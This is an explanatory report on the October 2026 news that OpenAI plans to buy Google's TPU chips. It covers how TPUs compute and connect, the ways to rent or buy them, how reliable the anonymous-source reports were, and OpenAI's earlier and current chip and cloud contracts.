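# OpenAI's plan to buy Google's AI chips (October 2026)

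## AI chips, TPUs and the ways to obtain them

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, plans to buy AI chips from its competitor Google, according to The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* (27 October 2026). The article relied on one unnamed source and gave no price, quantity or delivery date.

The chips are tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designed for its own data centres and has run there since 2015. A TPU is an accelerator, a processor built to do the arithmetic of AI models much faster than an ordinary computer processor. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which are sold by Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that GPUs bring in about 80% of accelerator revenue.

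### What the chips have to compute

A neural network passes lists of numbers through a stack of layers. To get one output of a layer, the computer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, arranged in a table called a matrix, and the computer gets all the outputs by multiplying the input list by that matrix. If it processes many lists at once, say one for each word of a question, the inputs form a matrix too.

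The steps between the multiplications involve very little arithmetic. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) is a study of where the time goes when training one layer of BERT, an early Google language model. Matrix-type operations made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time. Much of the remaining time went on moving numbers in and out of memory, so a chip that multiplies quickly can still be slow if memory can't supply the numbers fast enough.

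How much this matters depends on whether the chip is used for training or inference. Training, which sets a model's weights from data, processes whole passages of text at once. The chip uses each weight it fetches from memory on many words, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Inference, which runs the finished model to answer users, has two phases (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel, much as in training. It then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again at every step.

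*How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the example of a model with 200 billion weights at two bytes each, or 400 gigabytes in total. Split across 32 fourth-generation TPUs, that is 12.5 gigabytes per chip. Each chip needs about 10 milliseconds to read its share, so each new token takes at least that long. The arithmetic for one token is a multiplication and an addition per weight, which the chips could finish at their rated speed in less than 0.05 milliseconds. With a single user, the multipliers would therefore be idle more than 99% of the time.

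Operators avoid part of this problem by serving many users in one batch, so that each weight is used more times per fetch. But each conversation also has its own store of intermediate results, and Patel and Singh point out that the chip must reread that store for every token, however large the batch. This is why accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor. According to Ma and Patterson, one standard measure of arithmetic speed on Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, but memory speed rose only 17-fold.

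### How a TPU multiplies

Fetching a number also takes far more energy than calculating with it. Patel and Singh put one read from memory outside the chip at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for a calculation. The TPU's designers therefore tried to do as many calculations as possible with each number fetched. They used a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that pass numbers to their neighbours at every tick of the chip's clock.

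For example, suppose the input lists are (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weight matrix has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The first list gives 1×5 + 2×7 = 19 and 1×6 + 2×8 = 22, and the second gives 43 and 50.

The chip first loads the four weights into the four cells, where they stay. Inputs then enter from the left. The first number of each list goes along the top row, and the second goes along the bottom row one tick later. At each tick, a cell multiplies the input it has just received by its weight and adds any sum from the cell above. It then passes the total down and the input to the right.

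| Tick | Top left (weight 5) | Top right (weight 6) | Bottom left (weight 7) | Bottom right (weight 8) | Leaves the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | | | | |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 5 + 2×7 = 19 | | 19 |
| 3 | | 3×6 = 18 | 15 + 4×7 = 43 | 6 + 2×8 = 22 | 43 and 22 |
| 4 | | | | 18 + 4×8 = 50 | 50 |

The grid fetched eight numbers, four weights and four inputs, and used them for eight multiplications. Fetching both factors for every multiplication would have taken sixteen reads, plus more memory accesses to store and retrieve the partial sums. A larger grid saves more. With 256 columns, each fetched input is used in 256 multiplications.

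*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the first TPU, which had a grid of 256 by 256 cells (65,536 in total) and was built only for inference. Google started the project in 2013, after projecting that it would have to double its data centres if each user did three minutes of voice search a day. On Google's own workloads, the chip ran inference about 15 to 30 times as fast as the Nvidia GPU and Intel processor of the time, but memory speed limited four of the six applications tested.

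Large grids need large batches of inputs to run efficiently. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018) gives the processing time as 2N + B clock cycles for a batch of B inputs on an N×N grid. On a 256×256 grid, one input takes 513 cycles, while a batch of 1,000 takes 1,512, or about 1.5 cycles per input.

A GPU does the same multiplication differently. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, a GPU has thousands of general-purpose arithmetic units, each of which reads its operands from on-chip storage and writes its result back at every step, whereas a TPU cell passes its result directly to the next cell. Google makes TPUs, not GPUs, and its description fits the GPUs of 2015 better than today's. Nvidia has since added small matrix units called tensor cores. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) classes these as systolic too,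 though the weights move through them instead of staying in place. Nvidia's H100 has 528 tensor cores. Nvidia publishes few details about them, but *How to Think About GPUs* estimates that each can multiply two 8×8 matrices per tick.

The designs of TPUs and GPUs have converged, and they now differ mostly in the proportions of their parts. A TPU concentrates its arithmetic in a few big grids with very little control circuitry (2% of the first TPU's area), whereas a GPU spreads it over hundreds of small units that can run more varied programs. Patel and Singh conclude that GPUs remain the flexible default and that specialised chips such as TPUs are better for stable work in very large volumes.

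### How TPUs become one machine

Large models do not fit in one chip's memory, so they are split across many chips that must constantly exchange data. Google's inter-chip interconnect links each TPU directly to its nearest neighbours, four in a two-dimensional layout and six in a three-dimensional one. Additional links connect opposite edges of the layout, forming a torus. This roughly halves the maximum number of links data must cross to get from one chip to another.

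Nvidia can connect up to 256 H100s so that any one reaches any other in a single hop, according to *How To Scale Your Model*, but a message between distant TPUs has to pass through other chips. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives 16 hops between the farthest pair in a torus of 8×8×16 chips. A torus needs the same number of links per chip at any size, which keeps the wiring cheap. Google connects 9,600 of its current training TPUs this way.

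Machines of that size need more than fixed cables, because some part of them is nearly always broken. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes Google's solution. The building block is a cube of 64 chips (4×4×4), which fills one rack and is wired internally with copper. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 optical links, so 96 fibre connections leave the rack. They run to 48 optical circuit switches, and each switch takes a pair of links from opposite faces of the cube. A switch has 128 working ports, enough for two links from each of 64 cubes, or 4,096 chips in total.

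Inside the switch, tiny mirrors tilt to steer light from one fibre into another. This saves power because the light isn't converted into electricity and back, as it would be in an ordinary network switch (Deutscher, 2026, *Oracle brings Google’s TPUs to its cloud, adds ChatGPT integrations*). The mirrors take milliseconds to move. If a rack fails, the operator can swap in another from anywhere in the building without touching a cable, and can start using each new rack as soon as it is ready instead of waiting for the whole machine. The optical network accounted for less than 5% of the fourth-generation system's cost and less than 3% of its power.

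A TPU is therefore of limited use on its own. A customer who wants to train one model on thousands of TPUs also needs the racks, links and switches.

### Renting and buying

Until recently the only way to use a TPU was to rent time on one in Google's cloud. The customer gets a virtual machine with full control over the software, and Google keeps the hardware. Reuters reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had begun renting Google's chips (Reuters, *OpenAI plans to buy Google's AI chips, The Information reports*, 2026).

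Customers will soon be able to rent TPUs from another company that hosts them. Oracle announced on the day of The Information's article that it would install TPUs in its own cloud from 2027. Deutscher describes this as the first time Google has supplied TPUs to another hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run very large public clouds.

The remaining route is a direct sale, in which the customer puts the chips in a data centre of its choice. Google began offering this to some customers in 2026. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, lists it as the most recent use of the chips and reports nearly 100 TPU customers of all kinds.

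The usual division of cost, work and risk looks like this:

| Route | Who pays for the chips up front | Who operates them | Who bears the loss if they stand idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting in Google's cloud | Google | Google | Google, unless the customer has promised a minimum payment |
| Renting from a host such as Oracle | The host, unless Google keeps ownership | The host | Whoever owns the chips, unless the customer has promised a minimum payment |
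| Direct sale | The customer | The customer, or a firm it hires | The customer |

The exceptions in the last column can change how much risk a company takes on. A tenant that commits to paying for a fixed amount of capacity over five years carries nearly the same risk as an owner, even though it never paid the purchase price of the chips. A buyer can borrow that price or pay it in instalments. Someone else then provides the cash at the start, but the buyer still owes it if demand falls short. A company's exposure therefore depends more on what it has promised to pay, and for how long, than on whether it "bought" or "rented" its chips.

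### What a gigawatt of capacity means

Companies usually state the size of large chip deals in gigawatts of electric power. A data centre can hold only as many chips as it can power and cool, and power is easier to compare across suppliers than a count of chips that differ in speed and size. One gigawatt, or a billion watts, used continuously for a year comes to 8.76 terawatt-hours. That is 1.8% of the 485 terawatt-hours that all the world's data centres used in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures that Patel and Singh cite.

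According to *OpenAI，计划采购谷歌TPU* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August 2026 that OpenAI's existing and planned use of Nvidia equipment up to 2030 came to about 12 gigawatts. Running at full power all year, that equipment would consume more than a fifth of the 2025 world total.

A figure in gigawatts does not determine the amount of computing, because newer chips do more per watt. The figure is also ambiguous, because it may cover only the chips or the whole servers. The difference can be large, according to power ratings that Jouppi and colleagues give for the servers Google ran in 2015. Four of the first TPUs had a combined rating of 300 watts, which was 35% of the 861-watt rating of the server that held them. In the Nvidia server of the same period, the accelerators accounted for 65%.

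The building also uses power, mainly for cooling and through losses in electrical equipment. Engineers express this as power usage effectiveness, the power entering the site divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. At a ratio of 1.2, for example, a site that draws one gigawatt from the grid delivers about 830 megawatts to its servers and network, and the accelerators get only part of that. One gigawatt of chips is therefore a considerably larger order than the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre. 财联社 reported Huang's figure of 12 gigawatts without stating whether he meant chips or data centres.

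## The reports of 27 and 28 October 2026 and what has been confirmed since

Public knowledge of the planned purchase comes from one or two unnamed people. As of 5 December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Google was known to have confirmed or denied it, and there was no known contract.

### Three reports within a day

The Information was the first to report the plan, on Tuesday 27 October, citing a single source. Its article referred to a "planned purchase" and to what "any deal" would mean, so it did not present the purchase as settled. A Portuguese-language summary, *OpenAI busca alternativa à Nvidia e mira chips de IA do Google* (Mozelli, 2026), was online at 01:42 UTC on 28 October, when it was still Tuesday evening in the Americas.

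Bloomberg then reported the plan, citing its own unnamed source. In its article, which ran in India as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026), Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI "intends" to buy the chips. The source, who asked for anonymity because the discussions were private, said the final terms of any deal were not yet known. OpenAI and Google declined to comment.

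The remark about final terms may mean that the companies had not settled them, or that they had settled them without the source knowing. The mention of discussions makes the first reading more likely. If so, the companies were still negotiating in late October and either could withdraw.

Reuters relayed The Information's article, which it credited, and had no source of its own for the plan. It asked both companies for comment. OpenAI declined, and Google did not immediately respond. Reuters had asked outside business hours, which probably explains why its account differs from Bloomberg's, in which Google declined to comment.

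Bloomberg and Reuters published within hours of each other. 财联社 had published a Chinese-language account that matches Bloomberg's by 05:08 UTC on Wednesday, and a Bangladeshi news site carried the Reuters article at 05:41.

Three news organisations therefore reported the plan, but their reports relied on at most two people. Bloomberg did not say whether its source was the person who had spoken to The Information. If it was someone else, Bloomberg's article corroborates The Information's report. Otherwise, it adds only the judgement of a second set of journalists that this person was in a position to know about the plan.

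The source or sources may also have had an interest in the news coming out. It appeared the day before Alphabet, Google's parent company, published its quarterly results, and news of a rival supplier could help OpenAI bargain with Nvidia. There is no evidence that either motivated the disclosure, but the possibility is a reason not to treat an anonymous account of unfinished talks as a forecast of their outcome.

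### What nobody reported

None of the three reports gave the basic terms of the purchase.

| Missing detail | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Price | Whether TPUs would cost OpenAI less than Nvidia's GPUs |
| Quantity | Whether this is a trial or a large part of OpenAI's computing |
| Chip version | Whether the chips are mainly for training or for inference, since Google's current generation has a separate chip for each |
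| Delivery date | When OpenAI could use the chips, and which rival chips would be on sale by then |
| Location | Who has to provide the building, the power and the network |
| Existence of a contract | Whether either company has to go through with it |

Without a known quantity, a plan "to buy Google's AI chips" could describe anything from a small trial to a very large order. Huang wrote in August that OpenAI had committed to spend roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030, according to a newsletter post of 29 October (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). If that sum covers the same equipment as Huang's figure of 12 gigawatts, which could grow to about 16 according to 财联社, one gigawatt costs about $50 billion. At that rate, a 20-megawatt trial would cost $1 billion and a two-gigawatt order $100 billion, though TPUs may well have a different price.

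There is a little indirect evidence on when OpenAI would receive any chips. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, had said before the reports that the company would book a small percentage of the revenue from its TPU sales agreements by the end of 2026 and the vast majority in 2027, according to Reuters. Companies usually book hardware revenue around the time of delivery, so Google's earlier customers are probably waiting for most of their chips until 2027. An order still under discussion in late October 2026 would probably not arrive sooner, unless Google gave OpenAI priority.

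The location and legal form are harder to guess. "Buy" may not mean a direct sale, because people in the industry use the word loosely. Parekh notes that Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor and another large TPU customer, gets some of its TPU systems on five-year leases from Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips.

Oracle also plans to host TPUs. Citing The Information, Parekh writes that Oracle is buying the chips for large customers it shares with Google. Parekh does not name OpenAI as one of them but invites readers to "connect the dots", because Oracle already supplies OpenAI with data centres. OpenAI's involvement is therefore a guess, though a plausible one. If it is right, some of the TPUs attributed to OpenAI could be the same chips as Oracle's, and adding the two orders together would count those chips twice.

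### Retellings that went too far

Within two days, some writers were presenting the plan as more settled than the reports had. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI wants to buy AI chips from Google to reduce its reliance*, correctly attributes the plan to The Information but refers to "this agreement" and describes the financial arrangements as confidential, which implies that the two companies had agreed on terms and were keeping them secret. The Information had written only that it couldn't learn the terms, and Bloomberg's source said the final terms were not yet known. Neither report established that there was an agreement.

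Parekh made a different mistake, writing near the top of the post that "OpenAI said" it planned to buy TPUs. OpenAI had not said this, and had declined to comment to both Bloomberg and Reuters. The post correctly credits The Information further down, but a reader who stopped at the opening would think OpenAI had announced the plan.

Some headlines also gave a motive. According to Kitson's, OpenAI wants to rely less on Nvidia, and according to Mozelli's, it is looking for an alternative. Bloomberg instead described the purchase as part of a wider effort to add computing power quickly, which does not have to mean buying less from Nvidia. OpenAI has not publicly given a reason.

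Constantin (2026) stays closer to the evidence in *OpenAI reportedly plans to buy Google’s TPU chips alongside Nvidia*. The article attributes the plan to The Information, states that the outlet has not verified it, and describes the consequences of a purchase only in the conditional.

### A job listing and a cloud announcement

A job listing from the same period provides further evidence that does not depend on anonymous sources. According to Parekh, OpenAI was advertising for an engineer to lead the optimisation of its most advanced models on TPUs, for both training and inference. The listing suggests serious intent, though one vacancy is not the "team" that Parekh calls it.

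Much of the work in such jobs is specific to one kind of chip, so a company has little reason to pay for it unless it expects to run real workloads on that chip. A comparable OpenAI listing from September 2026, *Software Engineer, Trainium*, is for work on an accelerator made by Amazon, and OpenAI counts Amazon's chips among its sources of computing power. The engineer is to write kernels (small, hand-tuned programs for single operations of a model), extend the compiler that translates a model's code into instructions for the chip, and find whatever slows the model on that hardware.

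In August 2026, OpenAI posted a general listing for accelerator engineers that asked for experience with data-centre chips and gave TPUs as one example, alongside custom silicon. This is much weaker evidence than a listing for a job working on TPUs, because OpenAI could have wanted such people for its own chip. Bloomberg noted in its report on the plan that Richard Ho, who runs OpenAI's internal chip team, previously worked on TPUs at Google.

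Even the TPU-specific listing doesn't show whether OpenAI will buy the chips, because the software work is much the same whether OpenAI owns them, rents them from Google or uses them in another company's data centre. The listing does suggest that OpenAI wants its leading models to run well on TPUs. Its reference to training is notable because the Trainium job is about inference, and training a leading model on TPUs would take Google's complete systems, not just the chips.

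The other piece of evidence is OpenAI's announcement, in the week before the reports, that it would make its most advanced models available through Google Cloud, having already made a similar move with Amazon's cloud, according to Constantin. OpenAI is the supplier in this arrangement, whereas Google would be the supplier in the chip purchase. The announcement shows that the two companies were willing to do business with each other despite competing in AI products and search. This makes a chip deal more plausible, but it is not direct evidence of one, because Google Cloud also rents out Nvidia GPUs and could serve OpenAI's models on those.

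The announcement offers another possible explanation for the job listing. If Google is to serve OpenAI's models to its cloud customers, both companies could benefit from versions that run efficiently on Google's chips. That would explain the inference part of the job, but the training part fits better with OpenAI using TPUs to develop its models.

### Share prices

No known reliable account ties a move in the shares of Nvidia, Alphabet or Broadcom to The Information's article. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 10% after hours on Wednesday 28 October, but Parekh attributes this to the quarterly results published that day. Investors were reacting to the cost of Alphabet's data centres and to its negative free cash flow, meaning it had spent more cash than its business brought in.

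The OpenAI story's effect on share prices would be hard to isolate in any case. Oracle's TPU announcement came on the same day as the first report, and Anthropic's share-sale filing that week showed investors how much the company had committed to spend on TPUs. All three were relevant to how much business Google's chips might take from Nvidia, so any of them could have caused a fall in Nvidia's shares or a rise in Broadcom's.

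### From 29 October to early December

The strongest later claim comes from the French trade publication LeMagIT. According to the summary of its article *L'idée discutable d'OpenAI d'acheter des puces à Google Cloud* (2026), published on 2 November, OpenAI "confirme à demi-mot" (half-confirms) that it will equip the data centres dedicated to its AI with TPUs. The summary quotes no statement by OpenAI, and no known public statement fits the description. OpenAI's last known response was its refusal to comment on 28 October. LeMagIT may have been referring to the job listing, or to something OpenAI told it privately, but without OpenAI's words the claim does not count as confirmation.

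Google had an obvious occasion to name OpenAI as a buyer when Alphabet presented its results on 28 October, but its executives spoke only in general terms in the remarks that Parekh reports. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, described strong demand for TPU systems from "a wide range of customers", and Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, mentioned AI labs among the sources of demand. Their remarks are compatible with an OpenAI order, but Anthropic's orders alone would have justified the reference to AI labs.

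As of 5 December 2026, there was no known announcement of a signed deal, denial by either company, or comment from Nvidia on the plan. A passing remark in an interview or a filing may have been missed.

More than five weeks after The Information's article, OpenAI was not known to have denied or played down the story, which is slight evidence that the plan is real. The company is evidently willing to play down such stories. Constantin recalls that soon after Reuters reported in June 2025 that OpenAI was renting Google's chips, OpenAI said publicly that it had no active plans to use them in its products.

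The lack of an announcement is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI has placed an order. Alphabet described TPU sales as a meaningful contributor to its cloud growth without giving a figure, so an order from OpenAI could enter its accounts without outsiders seeing it. The talks could also still be under way, or have ended without a deal.

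## OpenAI and Google's chips before autumn 2025

In June 2025, The Information and Reuters reported that OpenAI was renting Google's TPUs to run ChatGPT. OpenAI played down the story two days later. At the time, OpenAI got nearly all its chips from Nvidia and was trying to depend less on Microsoft, which had long been its only cloud provider.

### Nvidia's chips in Microsoft's cloud

OpenAI has used Nvidia's hardware since its early days. In 2016, Huang personally delivered Nvidia's first DGX supercomputer to the San Francisco office of OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, according to Newsio's *Altman, Huang and the last-minute negotiations* (2025).

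OpenAI could still choose its cloud provider in those years, and it sometimes chose Google. In 2018 it used 256 Nvidia GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores in Google Cloud to train a team of bots to play the video game Dota 2, according to The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018). It also trained GPT-2, an early text generator, on 256 cores of Google's third-generation TPU, according to The Register (2020).

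That freedom ended in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion and OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would become its "exclusive cloud provider". The contract also ruled out TPUs, because Google kept them in its own data centres. Microsoft was developing an AI chip that it hoped OpenAI would adopt, but the project ran into delays, according to The Information's *Google Convinces OpenAI to Use TPU Chips in Win Against Nvidia* (2025). Microsoft supplied OpenAI with Nvidia GPUs instead.

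According to the same article, OpenAI spent more than $4 billion on Nvidia servers in 2024, split almost evenly between training and inference, and was projected to spend nearly $14 billion on AI servers in 2025. If half of the 2025 sum also went to inference, cutting inference costs by 10% would save about $700 million a year.

### How Microsoft's exclusivity loosened

In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity in return for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could go elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, remained exclusive to Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

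OpenAI soon benefited from the change. That spring, ChatGPT's new image generator became so popular that it strained the servers OpenAI was renting from Microsoft, and OpenAI turned to Google Cloud for more, The Information reported. A source told Reuters that Google and OpenAI had already been discussing an arrangement for months, but that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had prevented them from signing (*Exclusive-OpenAI taps Google in unprecedented cloud deal despite AI rivalry, sources say*, 2025).

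In 2026, Microsoft announced an amended agreement that loosened its terms further. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, but OpenAI may serve all its products from any cloud.

### The cloud agreement

Reuters first reported OpenAI's agreement with Google on 10 June 2025, citing three unnamed sources. One of them said the companies had finalised it in May. Google would provide computing capacity for training and running OpenAI's models. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft declined to comment.

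The article mentioned that Google was offering TPUs to more outside customers, but not that OpenAI would use them. The agreement did not have to involve TPUs, since Google also rented out Nvidia servers. According to The Information, Google had ordered more than $10 billion of Nvidia's Blackwell server chips and still earned significantly more from renting out Nvidia servers than from TPUs.

OpenAI confirmed the cloud agreement about five weeks later by adding Google to the list of suppliers on its website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI adds Google Cloud as supplier to meet AI compute demands* (2025). The list covered the business and education versions of ChatGPT and the API, according to 9to5Google. It did not show which chips OpenAI was using, but ZenML describes a fleet of GPU machines that OpenAI runs on Google Cloud, so at least some of the capacity has come from Nvidia chips.

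### The report that OpenAI was renting TPUs

On 27 June 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI had recently begun renting TPUs through Google Cloud to power ChatGPT and other products, citing one person involved in the arrangement. Reuters published *OpenAI turns to Google’s AI chips to power its products, source says* (2025) the same day, citing its own source. As in 2026, nobody outside the two newsrooms could tell whether both reports relied on the same person.

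OpenAI rented the TPUs mainly in the hope of making inference cheaper, according to The Information's source. The article also presented the rental as part of an effort to depend less on Microsoft and Nvidia. It was unclear whether OpenAI wanted TPUs for training, or whether Google was offering discounts or credits to win its business.

Both articles described this as OpenAI's first meaningful use of non-Nvidia chips, but OpenAI had already used TPUs to train GPT-2, one of its most ambitious projects at the time.

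The Information also reported, citing one unnamed Google Cloud employee, that Google was not renting its most powerful TPUs to OpenAI. Reuters repeated the claim with that attribution and did not report any confirmation of its own. The Decoder wrote that an employee had "confirmed" the restriction, which overstates the evidence, because that employee was the only source.

If the employee was right, Google may have been withholding its stronger chips from all its cloud customers, not just its rival OpenAI. The Information inferred that Google was keeping them mainly for the teams developing its own Gemini models, but did not report whether other cloud customers could rent them.

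The article also reported that Google had been asking other cloud companies, including CoreWeave, whether they would install TPUs in their data centres for one of its customers. Jacinda Mein, a Google Cloud spokesperson, confirmed on the record that Google was looking for outside space and power to meet one customer's short-term needs, but did not name the customer. If it was OpenAI, the company probably wanted far more TPUs than a test would require, but it could have been another TPU customer, such as Anthropic.

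### What OpenAI's denial excluded

An OpenAI spokesperson responded on Sunday 29 June. Reuters (2025) reported the next day that OpenAI was in early testing with some TPUs but had no plans to deploy them at scale "right now". Reuters opened the article with the broader statement that OpenAI had "no active plans" to use Google's chip to power its products.

Later accounts, including Constantin's in 2026, usually repeat the broader version. The two versions differ on whether OpenAI might have been using a modest number of TPUs to serve customers. Reuters paraphrased the spokesperson in both places, so OpenAI's exact words are unknown.

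| Possible use of TPUs | What the denial implied |
|---|---|
| Testing | OpenAI confirmed it |
| Serving a small share of ChatGPT's users | Excluded by the broader version, but not by the narrower one |
| Large-scale use in mid-2025 | Excluded by both versions |
| Large-scale use later | Left open by "right now" and "active" |

The denial also left the cloud agreement in place. Reuters added that most of the computing power would come from CoreWeave's GPU servers. This probably refers to the capacity OpenAI would get through Google, because the sentence directly follows one about the Google agreement, and OpenAI's main suppliers overall were Microsoft and Oracle. If so, the agreement was mostly a way for OpenAI to get more Nvidia chips.

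The denial supported the original story's claim that OpenAI had some arrangement to use Google's machines. Google was offering TPUs only through its own facilities at the time, so OpenAI could hardly have tested them otherwise. It was still disputed whether those TPUs were already being used to run ChatGPT for users and how many there were.

Later evidence favours OpenAI's account of the scale of its TPU use. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI had relied almost exclusively on Nvidia's chips for training and inference, and had recently added chips from the start-up Cerebras for inference. Axios mentioned neither TPUs nor AMD. Reuters had reported in June 2025 that OpenAI was actively using AMD's chips, so the omission of TPUs does not rule out minor use. But Axios' description would have been wrong if TPUs had been running a large part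 of ChatGPT for a year.

### Nvidia's reaction

Nvidia responded on X on Monday 30 June. It cited the Reuters article about the denial and said it was proud to partner with OpenAI and "continue powering the foundation of their work", according to Benzinga's *OpenAI Sticks With Nvidia*.

Nvidia's private reaction is known only from unnamed people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. According to TelecomLive's summary of the Journal's account, *‘Google news’ that reportedly made Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang call OpenAI CEO*, The Information's article caused "something of a stir" at Nvidia's headquarters, and Huang then called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to ask whether it was true. The Journal also reported, in a passage quoted in Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s CEO Jensen Huang ‘Scrambled’ To Rescue a Stalled Deal From Collapse*, that Huang signalled he was willing to revive stalled talks between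 the companies. Nvidia told Zuhair's publication that it did not require companies it invested in to use its technology, which does not address whether the call took place.

*How Altman Tied Tech's Biggest Players to OpenAI*, a Wall Street Journal article (Jin, 2025), reports that Nvidia first approached OpenAI soon after January 2025, when Altman announced the Stargate data-centre programme at the White House with SoftBank's chief executive. Huang had wanted to announce such a project himself, and Nvidia offered to help OpenAI raise the money for new data centres. The talks led to a letter of intent in September 2025, under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion. Because the talks began well before the news about TPUs, that news may have hastened the agreement but can't have been its origin.

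Some commentators have gone further and treated the TPU rental as leverage over Nvidia. Parekh, for example, writes that Nvidia "sprang into action", that a new deal followed, and that OpenAI said it had no current plans to use TPUs. This order suggests that OpenAI dropped Google's chips after Nvidia made a better offer, but OpenAI made that statement almost three months before the September agreement. Published accounts do not date Huang's call precisely, so it may have come before or after the statement.

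Siegler offers several possible explanations as questions, including whether Huang moved quickly to keep OpenAI away from Google's TPUs. The Decoder interpreted the rental as a message to Microsoft.

Some evidence supports the bargaining theory. Jin describes Altman as playing the technology companies off against one another, and Nvidia seems to have become more accommodating after the TPU story. But OpenAI could have gained bargaining power without planning to. It had ordinary reasons to try TPUs, since it was short of servers and wanted cheaper inference. No known report shows that it rented them, or leaked the news, to put pressure on Nvidia.

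Nvidia was also sensitive to such stories about companies other than OpenAI. According to Fortune's *Nvidia* (2025), Nvidia's shares fell by more than 2.5% in November 2025 after a report that Meta was considering TPUs, and the company said on X that it was "a generation ahead" of Google's chips.

### What the precedent implies for the 2026 report

Journalists correctly reported in June 2025 that OpenAI and Google were working together and that OpenAI had access to TPUs, but they appear to have overstated how much OpenAI was using the chips. This is only one case, but it suggests that a story like the October 2026 one is more likely to be wrong about scale than to be baseless. Readers who assume a very large order in 2026 are therefore guessing at the detail most likely to be wrong.

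The two stories of June 2025 also differed in sourcing. Reuters had three sources for the cloud agreement, which the companies had already finalized, and OpenAI confirmed it within weeks. Each newsroom cited one source for the TPU rental, and OpenAI disputed the scale within days. The sourcing for the 2026 claim resembles that of the TPU story, and the claim is less certain in one respect because it concerns a future purchase.

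The 2025 denial is weak evidence against the 2026 plan. OpenAI spoke only about its intentions at the time, when Google did not yet sell TPUs for use in customers' own data centres. Ordering the chips a year after testing them would not contradict that statement. The job listing that Parekh found also suggests ambitions beyond the early tests of 2025.

If OpenAI does comment, a denial that it plans to "buy" TPUs would not rule out renting them from Google or Oracle, and a denial that it plans to use them "at scale" would not rule out a trial.

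## OpenAI's contracts with other chip and cloud suppliers from autumn 2025

In mid-2025 OpenAI depended on Nvidia for nearly all its chips. By October 2026 it had large agreements with seven suppliers, and a purchase from Google would add to them.

The agreements differ in how legally binding they are. A letter of intent records what two companies plan to do but usually doesn't oblige them to do it. A term sheet sets out the main terms of a contract that the parties have yet to write. A signed cloud contract commits the customer to pay for computing capacity, though it may allow the customer to withdraw. Some of the agreements also include a share warrant, a right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price.

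| Agreed | Supplier | What OpenAI gets | Latest stated size | Legal form | Delivery period | Delivered by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Oracle | Cloud capacity | 6 gigawatts, about $300 billion | Cloud contract | About five years from 2027 for the main contract | A minority; most was still in development in September 2026 |
| September 2025; stake in early 2026 | Nvidia | GPU systems | About 12 gigawatts, up from 10 in the original letter | Letter of intent, then a separate $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares | Up to 2030 | Many GPUs through cloud companies; no public figure for the letter's first gigawatt |
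| October 2025 | AMD | Instinct GPUs | 6 gigawatts | Supply agreement with a share warrant | From the second half of 2026 | Almost certainly less than the first gigawatt |
| October 2025 | Broadcom | Chips of OpenAI's own design, starting with Jalapeño | 10 gigawatts | Term sheet | Second half of 2026 to the end of 2029 | No public figure; Broadcom plans 1.3 gigawatts in its 2027 fiscal year |
| October 2025 | Microsoft | Azure cloud services | $250 billion on top of earlier spending | Purchase commitment | No public timetable | No public figure |
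| November 2025; enlarged in February 2026 | Amazon | Cloud services, including 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips | $138 billion | Cloud contract | Eight years | No public figure |
| April 2026 (reported) | Cerebras | Use of servers with Cerebras chips | More than $20 billion, possibly $30 billion | Contract with share warrants | Three years | In use for inference by June 2026; no public figure |

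Most of the cloud figures come from 史 (2026), *6000亿美元→7500亿美元 OpenAI被曝大幅提高算力支出预测*. Amazon's agreement was worth $38 billion when the companies announced it in November 2025, and they enlarged it in late February 2026. The $300 billion figure for Oracle comes from AIStockWire's tally of signed contracts, *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). The Cerebras terms are less certain because they come from 新浪网's *全球算力告急！OpenAI豪掷1450亿疯狂囤算力* (2026), a Chinese summary of a press report. Cerebras makes unusually large chips, each taking up most of a silicon wafer.

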